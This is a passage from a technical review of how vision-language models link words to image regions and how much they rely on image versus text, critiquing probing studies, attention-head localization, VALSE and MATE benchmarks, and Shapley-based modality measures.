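|---|---|---|---|---|
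| None (random guessing) | 50.00 | 50.00 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| Attention, untrained copy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Attention, trained model | 52.04 | 53.68 | 75.10 | 54.47 |
| Hidden states, layer 1 | 56.86 | 53.68 | 93.51 | 93.35 |
| Hidden states, layer 5 | 59.12 | 52.59 | 94.05 | 92.62 |
| Hidden states, layer 12 | 58.40 | – | 93.44 | – |

Cao and colleagues call the classification results encouraging, but the type of a link depends on the phrase, whether or not it matches the box. "A dog" is an animal in any picture. They also built the classification task from linked pairs only, so the probe was never tested on wrong pairs. It could get every answer from the phrase alone or from the box alone, since the detector's features for a dog also show that it is an animal. Cao and colleagues concede that the phrase can give away the type, with their example of "a guard with a white hat".

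The scores fit this explanation because they are already above 93% at layer 1 and never exceed 94.26% in UNITER. If the model worked out the link gradually, the link should become easier to detect in later layers. The 12.5% baseline is also too low if some types are more common than others. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the phrase alone would probably score close to 94%.

For the attention probe, the untrained copies are a better baseline. The trained UNITER scores 17 points higher than its untrained copy, and the trained LXMERT scores about 12 points lower than its own. Cao and colleagues suggest that training dilutes the direct connection between a phrase and its box in LXMERT. But the task doesn't test that connection, so the fall is little evidence of how well LXMERT links phrases to boxes. LXMERT's attention does slightly better than UNITER's in detection.

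Only detection tests the link itself, and no probe gets above 59.12%. Cao and colleagues think this is because attention behaves differently for each type of link, so a probe trained on all the types together can't find a common pattern. That may be part of the reason, and mislabelled data may be another. They don't describe how they chose the pairs without a link. If some came from the detector's extra boxes, a second box around the same dog would count as unlinked to "a dog", and a probe that recognised the match would be marked wrong.

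The low scores probably understate what the models can do. LXMERT and UNITER did well above chance in the hat-and-glasses test, which requires linking the phrases to the people in the photograph to some extent.

### Three heads that locate the named object

*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found much clearer links in the attention of ten generative VLMs with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Because the image comes before the text in these models, attention runs only from text to image, which was the weaker direction in VALUE. For each head, Kang and colleagues map the attention weights from the last token of the phrase to each image patch. The average map over all heads is mostly noise, but a few individual heads highlight the object that the phrase describes.

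They found these heads using 1,000 photographs and phrases from RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase singles out one object in a photograph. They didn't use the correct boxes to select the heads.

1. For each head, they add up the weight on all image patches and average it over the 1,000 examples. They keep only heads above a threshold, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.
2. For each example, they arrange a head's weights as a grid, mark the patches with more than the average weight, and group marked patches that touch. They then compute the spatial entropy H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of marked patches in group i. One compact group gives 0, and four groups of equal size give log 4, or about 1.39.
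3. They count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy, and select the three heads with the highest counts.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the two highest-ranked were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14. To locate the object for a new phrase, Kang and colleagues smooth the three maps, add them, mark the patches with the most weight and draw a box around them. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

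| RefCOCO validation set | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | 73.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2 |
| GroundVLP (best earlier method without training) | 65.0 |
| Shikra-13B (VLM trained to output boxes) | 87.8 |
| CogVLM-17B (VLM trained to output boxes) | 92.8 |

Adding more heads didn't reliably help. In a related test, Kang and colleagues passed the box to SAM, a separate model that outlines objects, and scored how well its outline matched the object. The average score across the ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five.

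How the attention heads are chosen matters more than how many are used. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, choosing heads by both their total weight on the image and their entropy gave 87.2% correct boxes, compared with 23.9% for weight alone and 31.3% for entropy alone. Choosing the three best heads separately for each photograph gave 67.4%. A head can form a compact group of patches in one photograph by chance, and the group may be unrelated to the phrase. Heads that form compact groups across many photographs are more likely to be responding to the text.

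A head that always highlighted the largest object could also pass this selection. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each head's rank with how well its map covered the right object, and found a correlation above 0.7 in every model. A more direct control would be to keep the photograph, change the phrase, and check whether the highlighted region moves.

In VALUE, Cao and colleagues used annotated links to choose a separate head for each type of object, whereas Kang and colleagues use the same three heads for every phrase. UNITER's best head for people gave the linked pair the highest weight in a third of cases, while LLaVA's three heads find the right region in almost nine out of ten photographs. The two measures differ, but the gap is too large to come only from the scoring.

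Neither study shows that the model's answers depend on these heads. Kang and colleagues read the box off the attention maps, and the model never outputs it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out that researchers dispute whether a high attention weight means a token matters to the output. The maps can still help explain an error. Given a photograph of a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", LLaVA-1.5-13B picked the wrong banana, and one head's map covered both the third and the fourth.

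### Pronouns

For VALSE's coreference items, Parcalabescu and colleagues used VisDial, a collection of dialogues about COCO photographs. Each item consists of a caption, a yes/no question with at least one pronoun, and the answer. The foil has the opposite answer. For example, "Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No" has a foil that ends in "Yes" instead. Half of the correct answers are "yes". There are 708 standard items from VisDial's training set and 104 "clean" ones from its validation set.

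The table shows results from the original study and from Parcalabescu and Frank's later tests of four generative models.

| VALSE coreference, per cent | Pairwise accuracy, standard | Pairwise accuracy, clean | Alignment accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text only) | 54.5 | 50.0 | – |
| CLIP | 52.1 | 49.7 | – |
| LXMERT | 46.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
| ViLBERT 12-in-1 | 75.7 | 69.2 | 54.4 |
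| BakLLaVA | 78 | 78 | 50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 83 | 78 | 55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 84 | 84 | 57 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88 | 77 | 85 |

CLIP and LXMERT score no better than chance, while the four generative models reach 77–88% when they choose between the two versions. Unlike VALSE's spatial items, these items are hard to guess from their wording alone, since GPT-2, which gets only the text, also scores close to chance. A stronger language model might still guess some answers from general knowledge, for example that someone on a motorcycle is probably wearing a helmet.

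When the models judge one text at a time, three of the four generative models fall to 50–57% on the standard items, mostly because they lean towards "yes" or "no" as they do on the spatial items. Only mPLUG-Owl3 does well in both formats. In the pairwise test, it scores 11 points lower on the clean items than on the standard ones, and with 104 clean items that gap is unlikely to be chance alone. This may be because it trained on some of VisDial's training dialogues, but that is a guess, and two of the other models show no drop.

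These items are a weak test of pronouns. In "A woman is driving a motorcycle. Is she wearing a helmet?", "she" can only mean the woman, and a model could answer correctly by checking for a helmet and ignoring the pronoun. In other items, such as "Is this outside?", the pronoun refers to the whole picture. So a high score mainly shows that a model can answer yes/no questions about a photograph.

CLIP's low score is equally hard to interpret, because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and a caption followed by a question and an answer is an unusual input for it. A stricter test would use a photograph of a man and a woman, only one of them wearing a hat, and ask both "Is she wearing a hat?" and "Is he wearing a hat?" after the same caption. The answers would differ, so a model that ignored the pronoun would get one wrong.

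Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) reused VALSE's items for one of the nine tasks in *FEWMMBENCH*, a benchmark of how well models learn from examples in the prompt. They tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, showing each the photograph with both texts, which is the easier of the two formats. A good score on this task therefore doesn't independently confirm that models resolve pronouns.

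Across the benchmark, models trained to follow instructions did well without any examples, and adding four or eight hardly helped. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples lowered scores for all the models. Dogan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning distracts models from the picture or introduces details that aren't in it.

### One object in a picture and in a list

MATE, a benchmark by Alonso and colleagues, has 5,500 questions about computer-generated scenes with three to ten geometric objects. With each picture, the model receives a list of the objects and their attributes, but the list leaves out one attribute that the question depends on.

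Suppose the model has to name the red object. The names are only in the list, and the colours are only in the picture. The model has to find the red object in the picture, notice that it is the only cylinder, and look up the cylinder's name in the list. Half of the questions require the reverse, such as giving the colour of "Object_0".

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the question and answer involve only the picture or only the list.

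| Model | Matching picture and list | Picture only | List only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.9 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.1 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.5 | 55.3 | 88.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.0 | 18.7 | 25.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL gets 80.1% of the matching questions right. If it erred only in finding things in the picture and in the list, it should get about 99% (0.997 × 0.994), so most of its errors must come from matching the two descriptions. When the strongest models are wrong, they usually give an attribute of another object in the scene. For Claude 3.5, only 3.6% of wrong answers matched no object.

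More objects make the task harder for the models but not for people. With ten objects, Claude 3.5 is almost 30 points behind the human participants. Qwen2.5-VL also does worse when it needs two or three attributes to tell the objects apart, and worst when only the 3D coordinates distinguish them. Perception may explain part of the difficulty with coordinates, because the picture-only questions cover colour and shape but don't test whether the model can judge coordinates from an image. Alonso and colleagues link the effect of crowded scenes to interference between the features of different objects, a problem related to how a model binds a colour to the right shape.

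Asking the models to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5's score by another 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by another 5.0, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by 1.2. With ten objects, Claude 3.5 still scored only 70.5%, compared with 95.8% for people. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. In MATE, newer and larger models generally did better, so current models would probably score higher.

### Why the results disagree

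Some of the disagreement arises because the tests require different things of the attention weights. Kang and colleagues' procedure picks the region with the most attention, so the weights need to be in the right order only within one photograph, whereas a detection probe like VALUE's classifies each pair separately, using one threshold for all photographs.

In an invented example, a head gives the linked phrase a weight of 0.30 and the wrong phrase 0.20 in one photograph, and 0.12 and 0.06 in another. The linked phrase has the higher weight both times, but no single threshold classifies all four pairs correctly. Long captions make this worse because the weights must sum to one over more tokens. The models' answers on VALSE show the same effect. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna gets 83% when it chooses between two versions of a text and 55% when it judges a single version.

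The number of plausible candidates matters too. VALSE's pronouns usually have only one plausible referent, whereas a scene in MATE can have ten objects that share most of their attributes. The models also differ in age and size. Kang and colleagues' three-head method located objects better in larger models. It also did better in LLaVA-1.5 than in the original LLaVA of the same size (86.5% against 80.3% for the 7-billion-parameter versions).

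Age and size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because LLaVA-1.5-13B appears in both Kang and colleagues' study and MATE. Its attention locates the named object in 87.2% of RefCOCO photographs, but it answers only 32.5% of MATE's matching questions correctly, not far above the 22.0% expected from guessing. The model also does badly on MATE's picture-only questions, so the difficulty may be the computer-generated scenes or the prompt format. Running the three-head procedure on MATE's scenes would show whether the model attends to the right object and still answers wrongly.

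## Measuring how much a model draws on image and text

A model may attend to the right object or answer correctly without relying on the image. Researchers have therefore tried to measure modality reliance directly, meaning how much a model's output depends on the image and how much on the text. Their methods give conflicting results. LXMERT, for example, relies more on the text, more on the image, or about equally on both, depending on the method.

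### Attention from the CLS token

One of the first attempts was part of VALUE, in which Cao and colleagues added up the attention that UNITER's CLS token gives to boxes and to words. For attention head j, the importance of an input M (the image or the text) is

I(M, j) = Σ αⱼ(CLS, i), summed over all tokens i in M

They averaged this over the 12 heads of each layer and over examples from Flickr30k Entities. They left out the weight on the two special markers, so the two scores add up to slightly less than one. On average the text scored higher than the image, especially in the middle layers, and they concluded that the text dominates the final decision. They call this result "consistent across both single- and two-stream models", although they ran the test only on UNITER.

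In an untrained copy of UNITER, the CLS token put 0.66 of its attention on the image and 0.28 on the text, nearly the same as an even spread over 36 boxes, 15 words and two markers (0.68 and 0.28). The trained model puts more on the text, so training must have moved a lot of attention from boxes to words. The number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the result.

The shift is harder to interpret, because by the middle layers the hidden state of "hat" may already contain information from the hat's box, so attention to the word could be a way of using the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a small attention weight can matter a great deal, and that there is no agreed way to combine the weights of many heads and layers into one score. Attention weights also have no sign. In CLIP, an attention-based relevance map gave a foil's false word about the same score as the correct word, and did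 not show whether either word had raised or lowered the match.

### Removing one input

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, removed one input and measured how much worse a model became at predicting a hidden part of the other. (This is Stella Frank; Parcalabescu's co-author is Anette Frank.) They tested LXMERT, ViLBERT, UNITER and two similar models, all started from BERT and trained on the same web captions. They used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities, with 14,433 links between phrases and objects.

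In the first test they hid the words of a phrase, such as "girl", and had the model predict them from the rest of the caption and the boxes. They then blanked the boxes that cover the girl, and then all the boxes. They gave each blanked box the average features of the whole dataset, so it resembled a normal input but carried no information about the photograph. They measured the loss in bits, −Σ log₂ p(hidden word), which grows as the model gives the hidden words less probability.

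The second test ran in the other direction. They hid the girl's box, along with any box that overlapped it, and the model had to predict which of 1,601 object classes it contained. They repeated this with the phrase masked and then with the whole caption masked. The target was the set of probabilities q that the object detector had assigned to the classes, and the loss was the KL divergence between q and the model's own probabilities p:

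KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_c q(c) log(q(c) / p(c))

Removing the whole image worsened word prediction by up to 25%. Removing the whole caption worsened box prediction by only 1–10%, and removing just the phrase worsened it by 0.5–3%. Removing text hurt LXMERT least and ViLBERT most. Frank and colleagues conclude that these models use images to understand text much more than they use text to understand images, which seems to contradict VALUE's findings.

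To find the cause, they retrained UNITER with a different image objective, in a different order, from random weights, and with other rules for hiding overlapping boxes. The imbalance remained each time. They still suspect the detector, which supplied the labels for the image task during training. They compared its labels with the nouns in the human-written captions for 10,159 objects whose noun was among the detector's classes. The detector's top class matched the noun only 38% of the time, and the noun was missing from its top ten in a quarter of cases. If the caption has "girl" and the training label is "woman", the caption is little help in predicting the label, so a model may learn to ignore the caption.

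This explanation is plausible but untested. When Frank and colleagues scored the models against the human nouns instead, the models still made almost no use of the text, even though the caption contained the answer. This result is consistent with the models having learned from noisy labels not to rely on the text, but confirming that would require training a model on clean labels.

The two percentages are also hard to compare because each is a relative change in a different loss. Part of the 25% may come from the blank image being an unusual input. With the image blanked, the models predicted words worse than a text-only BERT trained on the same captions, so blanking hurt their predictions more than losing the visual information alone should.

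### Swapping in a random image or question

A random photograph avoids the problem of the blank image, because each input is then an ordinary one. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, replace one input with the same kind of input from another test example, chosen at random, and measure the loss of accuracy:

P(M) = accuracy with the right inputs − accuracy with a random M

They average over five random replacements per example. To compare tasks, they divide P by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To compare models, they divide P by the model's own accuracy. The table shows LXMERT's results on VQA before either division.

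| LXMERT on VQA, per cent | Right inputs | Random image | Random question | Image score | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 68.97 | 36.46 | 27.41 | 32.51 | 41.56 |
| Yes/no | 85.30 | 64.58 | 63.84 | 20.72 | 21.46 |
| Number | 52.73 | 14.55 | 13.04 | 38.18 | 39.69 |
| Other | 60.86 | 16.81 | 3.47 | 44.05 | 57.39 |

The question score is higher, and Gat and colleagues take results like this as evidence that models rely more on the text. But the gap comes almost entirely from the last row. If "What is the man holding?" is replaced with "What colour is the hat?", a model will name a colour and be wrong. A person who looked carefully at the picture would be wrong too, so a high question score is not evidence that a model neglects the image. The yes/no row is more worrying. LXMERT still gets 64.58% right with a random photograph, compared with 49.49% for always giving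 the most common answer, so it relies a good deal on the wording of the question.

The score is most useful for catching shortcuts. CSS was the most accurate of three models on VQA-CP, a version of VQA in which the common answers differ between training and test data. On yes/no questions, its accuracy was 83.11% with the right image and 82.52% with a random one. Gat and colleagues traced this to its extra training examples, which had balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They trained another model, LMH, on the rebalanced answers without altering any image or question. Its accuracy over all question types rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, almost equal to CSS's 57.89%.

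They also report that newer, more accurate models tend to use the image less. Their VQA results don't fit this trend well, because LXMERT has both the highest accuracy and the highest image score of the four models tested on VQA.

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to accuracy-based measures applies here too, since a random photograph cannot lower the accuracy of an answer that was already wrong. They add that such measures fail on matching tasks. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, the caption describes a cat, and the model correctly reports a mismatch. With a random photograph the right answer is usually still "mismatch", so the image gets a score of zero even if the model compared the two carefully. A random photograph can also contradict the question, and how a model responds to a contradiction differs from how much it normally relies on the image.

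### Shapley values and T-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, MM-SHAP, ignores whether the output is right and measures how much each token changes it. It uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the tokens are the team, and the winnings are the model's output, for example the probability that an image and a caption match. If the input has n tokens and val(S) is the output when only the tokens in the set S are visible, the Shapley value of token j is

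φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

where S runs over all sets of tokens that leave out j. (The formula in *MM-SHAP* lacks a factor of 1/n, which makes no difference below because it cancels.) The second bracket is the change in output when j becomes visible. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before j. So φⱼ is the average change that token j causes when the tokens become visible one by one in random order. The values of all tokens add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything masked.

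T-SHAP is the text's share of the total, ignoring signs:

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), with Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over text tokens and Φ_I = Σ |φⱼ| over image tokens

Suppose a model scores a photograph against a caption. The text tokens are "man" and "hat", and the image tokens are a patch with the man and a patch with the hat. With everything masked, the score is 0.30. The word "hat" always adds 0.10, whatever the picture shows. "Man" and the man's patch add 0.20 when both are visible, and "hat" and the hat's patch likewise add 0.40. The man's patch also shows a scarf that the caption doesn't mention, which lowers the score by 0.20. With everything visible, the score is 0.80.

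Making the word "hat" visible adds 0.10, plus another 0.40 if the hat's patch is already visible. The patch comes before the word in half of the 24 possible orders, so the word's Shapley value is 0.10 + 0.40/2 = 0.30.

| Token | Effect on its own | Half of the shared effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "hat" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Man's patch | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Hat's patch | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

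The values add up to 0.50, which is 0.80 − 0.30. In absolute value, the text contributes 0.40 and the image 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so T-SHAP is 0.40/0.70, or 57%. Shapley values split any effect that needs both a word and a patch equally between the two. A model that only matched words to patches one to one would therefore score exactly 50%.

### Masking, patches and sampling

Computing val(S) requires hiding tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank replace a hidden word with BERT's mask token and set the pixels of a hidden patch to zero. They zero the pixels before LXMERT's object detector processes the image, because if they removed a box's features afterwards, features from neighbouring boxes could still carry information about it. They give the CLS token and the end-of-text marker a contribution of zero, because both collect information from image and text.

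They also divide the image into more and smaller patches when the caption is longer, so that the image and text have similar numbers of tokens. Most examples end up with 16 patches. Patch size affects the score. In the invented model, if one large patch covers both the man and the hat, its Shapley value is −0.10 + 0.20 = 0.10, because the two effects partly cancel. T-SHAP then rises from 57% to 80%, although neither the model nor the input has changed. Matching the token counts treats long and short captions alike, but another rule would give different scores.

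An input of 40 tokens has about a trillion possible subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank randomly sample 2n + 1 subsets for an input of n tokens, or 81 here. For LXMERT this took 15 seconds per image-text pair, because the detector has to run again on every masked image. They argue that the sampling errors average out over a dataset. That holds for signed values, but T-SHAP uses absolute values, which random error makes larger on average. With equal numbers of text and image tokens, this could pull T-SHAP towards 50%.

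Averaged over VALSE, T-SHAP was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF, a 2021 model that combines separate encoders with joint layers. For individual examples, T-SHAP was almost unrelated to accuracy, with correlations mostly around 0.02. One ALBEF version, trained further on VQA, rejected every true caption in VALSE and still had a T-SHAP of 62.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it a strength that the measure works on a model that fails the task. In such a case, though, T-SHAP describes what changes a useless score.

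### Why the results for LXMERT disagree

| How researchers tested LXMERT | Task | Result | Input that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the caption (Frank and colleagues) | Predicting hidden boxes | About 1% worse, the smallest loss of five models | Image |
| Random replacement (Gat and colleagues) | VQA | Loses 32.5 points with a random image, 41.6 with a random question | Text |
| Deleting one input (Parcalabescu and Frank) | VQA | 31% correct without the image, 8% without the text | Text |
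| T-SHAP | VQA | 51.5% | About equal |
| T-SHAP | VALSE, true captions | 41.9% | Image |
| T-SHAP | COCO photographs with their own captions | 35.5% | Image |
| T-SHAP | COCO photographs with random captions | 62.8% | Text |

Parcalabescu and Frank side with Frank and colleagues and disagree with Gat and colleagues, based on the 41.9% result. But Gat and colleagues tested LXMERT on VQA, where T-SHAP is 51.5%, slightly favoring the text. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in tasks, which can shift the result substantially. In the last two rows, T-SHAP rises from 35.5% to 62.8% on the same kind of photograph when the caption no longer fits.

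The rows also cover different models. Frank and colleagues used an LXMERT trained on web captions. Parcalabescu and Frank used the original, trained on COCO, VQA and GQA, and also a version for answering questions. Two such versions behaved quite differently in the hat-and-glasses test by Nikolaus and colleagues, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

The measures would differ even with the same model and the same task. In the invented example, hiding both patches lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, and hiding both words lowers it to 0.10, so an ablation would find that the text matters much more. T-SHAP gives the text a 57% share, and adding up the Shapley values with their signs gives it 80%. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Ablation measures what the model loses without an input, including every effect that needs both inputs, while Shapley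 values divide those effects between the two. On VQA the loss also depends on the task, since no model can answer a question it hasn't received. Parcalabescu and Frank make the same point about the 31% and the 8%.

A model's accuracy without the image depends on how it is measured. On VQA, LXMERT gets 31% with the image deleted and 36.5% with a random photograph, while Tan and Bansal's text-only baseline got 44.3%. The test sets differ slightly, but a model trained with images probably does worse without them than a model trained only on text. Deleting the image may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the question alone.

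### Generative models and the length of the prompt

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank extended T-SHAP to the four generative VLMs that they also tested on VALSE. Because these models generate an answer token by token, each input token has a Shapley value for every output token. Parcalabescu and Frank divided each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token, averaged over the output tokens, and computed T-SHAP as before. They split most images into 36 patches instead of 16 because prompts are longer than captions. They used 100 examples per dataset.

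| Per cent | T-SHAP, VQA answer | T-SHAP, explanation of the answer | T-SHAP, step-by-step reasoning | T-SHAP, choosing a COCO caption | Accuracy, choosing a COCO caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 88 | 99 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | 96 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 92 | 100 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 100 |

All four models rely much more on text than on the image when they answer questions, though they use the image more when explaining their answers than when giving them. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports that earlier work on vision-language models commonly found a preference for language. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the cause is the models' architecture and training or test questions that reveal too much about the answer.

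In the last two columns, the models pick the caption that fits a photograph 99–100% of the time, which they could hardly do without the image. Yet the text's contribution, measured by T-SHAP, is still 87–96%. A high T-SHAP therefore doesn't mean that a model could do without the image.

The prompt may explain part of the high figure. When the task is to choose a caption, the prompt contains a question, both captions and the words "The correct answer is:", followed by an opening bracket. If the experimenter masks that ending, the model may no longer reply with a letter, and the probability of the right letter falls sharply. The ending therefore gets a large Shapley value although it contains nothing about the photograph. If the invented model above also had an instruction with a Shapley value of 0.30, its T-SHAP would rise from 57% to 70%, with no change in how the model uses the words and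 patches that matter.

Parcalabescu and Frank reply that they match the number of patches to the length of the text. This keeps the counts similar, but instructions can still receive credit. Length alone is probably not the main cause. On VALSE, where the prompt has to hold two captions, the models' average T-SHAP is within two points of their VQA figures. The lower values for explanations fit the idea that instructions matter, because the end of a prompt should affect the first letter of an answer more than the tenth word of an explanation. But averaging over many output words could also lower the values by cancelling effects that change sign. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. A direct test would add neutral instructions to the same question and recompute T-SHAP, once counting the instructions and once holding them fixed.

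Later studies have changed the procedure in ways that reduce the problem. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), on models that transcribe speech from sound and video, leaves the prompt and special tokens out of the count. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) treats the whole image as one player and the whole text as the other, so the number of tokens no longer matters. If D(M) is the fall in the log-probability of the model's output when the experimenter masks M, the image's value is

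φ_I = ½ [D(image) + D(image and text) − D(text)]

and the text's value follows by exchanging the two. This takes only four runs of the model. However, it nets helpful and unhelpful patches against each other, as with the single large patch above, and any instructions that belong to the text still count.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, also drop the template and the instructions, masking only question tokens and groups of image patches. They average the Shapley values within each input instead of adding them up, so a longer question doesn't automatically count for more. They also object that T-SHAP ignores direction, and replace the model's output with a measure of how far a set of tokens S pulls the answer towards what the model would say from the text alone:

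v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

Here p_text is the model's distribution over the possible answers without the image, p_S the one with only the tokens in S visible, and p_∅ the one with all of them masked. A positive value means that S brings the answer closer to the text-only one. Their final score, LPB (Language Prior Bias), is

LPB = φ̄_T − [ln(1 + exp(−φ̄_I)) − ln 2]

where φ̄_T and φ̄_I are the average Shapley values of the question tokens and the image groups. The score is low when the image pulls the answer away from the text-only one.

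The main results come from VLind-Bench-LP, whose pictures contradict common sense. Pooling nine recent models, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found that accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15% for the tenth with the highest. Much of this gap results from the test's design. The text-only answer usually follows common sense and is therefore wrong, so LPB, which measures closeness to that answer, will be high on errors. On ordinary photographs, which are a fairer test, LPB separated the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B from its correct answers with an AUC of 0.63 on one dataset and 0.64 on another, modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

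They also trained eight of the models to lower their LPB, using questions about ordinary photographs. Accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP was on average 4.5 points higher than after the same training without the extra objective, and seven of the eight models improved. Reliance on the text therefore caused some of the errors on that benchmark.

LPB cannot replace T-SHAP for ranking models, because its scale depends on each model's own text-only answers. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues advise against comparing LPB averages between models. A high score isn't always a fault, since a model should rely on the text for some questions, such as which colour people associate with stop signs.

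Estimating Shapley values is also slow for current models, whose images can take up more than a thousand tokens. A careful estimate for Qwen3-VL-8B took 1,500 runs and 23 seconds per example. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the values from the model's hidden states. This took 0.13 seconds and gave LPB scores that correlated at about 0.99 with those from the slower method.

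### Accuracy with and without the image

The simplest measure is to run a benchmark with and without its images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* does this with 540 images and four new questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three of the four with the help of an existing question about the image and the fourth from the image alone. Six open models scored only 1–9% on the new questions without the images, and adding the images raised their average accuracy by 16 to 45 points. On the existing questions, which came from 21 older benchmarks, the models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them.

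All six models depend on the image for most of their correct answers here. The gains from adding the image range from 16 to 45 points, but this range overstates how much the models differ in their reliance on it. Accuracy without the image is close to zero for all six, so the gain is nearly equal to accuracy with the image. Phi-4 Multimodal averages 20.2% over the four kinds of question, so it cannot gain more than 20.2 points, while Qwen3.5-9B averages 50.8%. If these two models have the smallest and largest gains, the image accounts for 79% of Phi-4 Multimodal's accuracy and 89% of Qwen3.5-9B's, a much smaller difference.

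The low scores on the older questions are surprising, since the models in Yuan and colleagues' study answered many benchmark questions correctly without the images. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain some of the difference. A model may also refuse to answer when the image is missing, and a grader will mark the refusal wrong even if the model could have guessed the answer. An experimenter can check for this by telling the model to give its best guess both with and without the image, and by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

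## Giving the model an image and a text that disagree

Suppose a photograph shows a man wearing a hat, but the text beside it says he is holding the hat. If someone asks where the hat is, the model's answer shows whether it followed the image or the text. The usual score is the share of answers that match the text, out of all answers that match either source.

Removing an input shows what the model loses without it, whereas a conflict test shows which input the model follows when it has both. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the results of these two tests can differ widely. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.4% of the questions in a conflict benchmark correctly from the image alone and 87.9% from the text alone. When the two disagreed, it gave the image's answer 47.3% of the time and the text's 42.2%. At the strongest blur they applied to the images, the model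 still answered 65.1% correctly from the image alone, but it chose the image's answer over a conflicting text in only 3.2% of cases.

### Contradictory captions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures from five datasets with captions that gave the wrong label, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked four models of 7 billion parameters either what was in the image or what the caption said, with five answer options that always included both labels. Because each question named the source to use, it had a right answer.

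Accuracy fell for almost every model and dataset, and most wrong answers were the label from the source the model wasn't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the image, so they lean towards the image. LLaVA-1.5 followed the caption on two datasets. Qwen2.5-VL mostly reported the source it was asked about, except on the CIFAR datasets, where it reported the image correctly only 31–35% of the time and the caption 98% of the time. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they may have been weak evidence.

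Linear probes suggest that the models had the information they needed. On the Pascal VOC dataset, probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy after the early layers, whether the question asked about the image or the caption. Recovering the caption's label is unsurprising, since it is a word in the prompt. Another probe distinguished matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly in the last layers.

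Hua and colleagues then sorted the hidden states into as many clusters as there were labels. They compared the clusters with the image labels and with the caption labels, using a measure equivalent to the NMI in VALUE's fusion test. The more closely the clusters matched the requested source relative to the other, the more accurate the model was (r = 0.94 over all models, datasets and questions). But this correlation is from the last layer, where hidden states probably group by the answer the model is about to give, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

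To look for a cause, they multiplied the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by 21 factors from −10 to 10, where 1 leaves the head unchanged. They did this at the last token of the prompt, using 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC, with questions about the image and questions about the caption. For some heads, which they call router heads, increasing the factor made the model favour whichever source the question asked about. For others, called promotion heads, it made the model favour the same source regardless of the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one head of each kind at a factor of 10.

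| Qwen2.5-VL | Asked about image, Pascal VOC | Asked about image, CIFAR-10 | Asked about caption, Pascal VOC | Asked about caption, bird colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Router head × 10 | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 73.2 |
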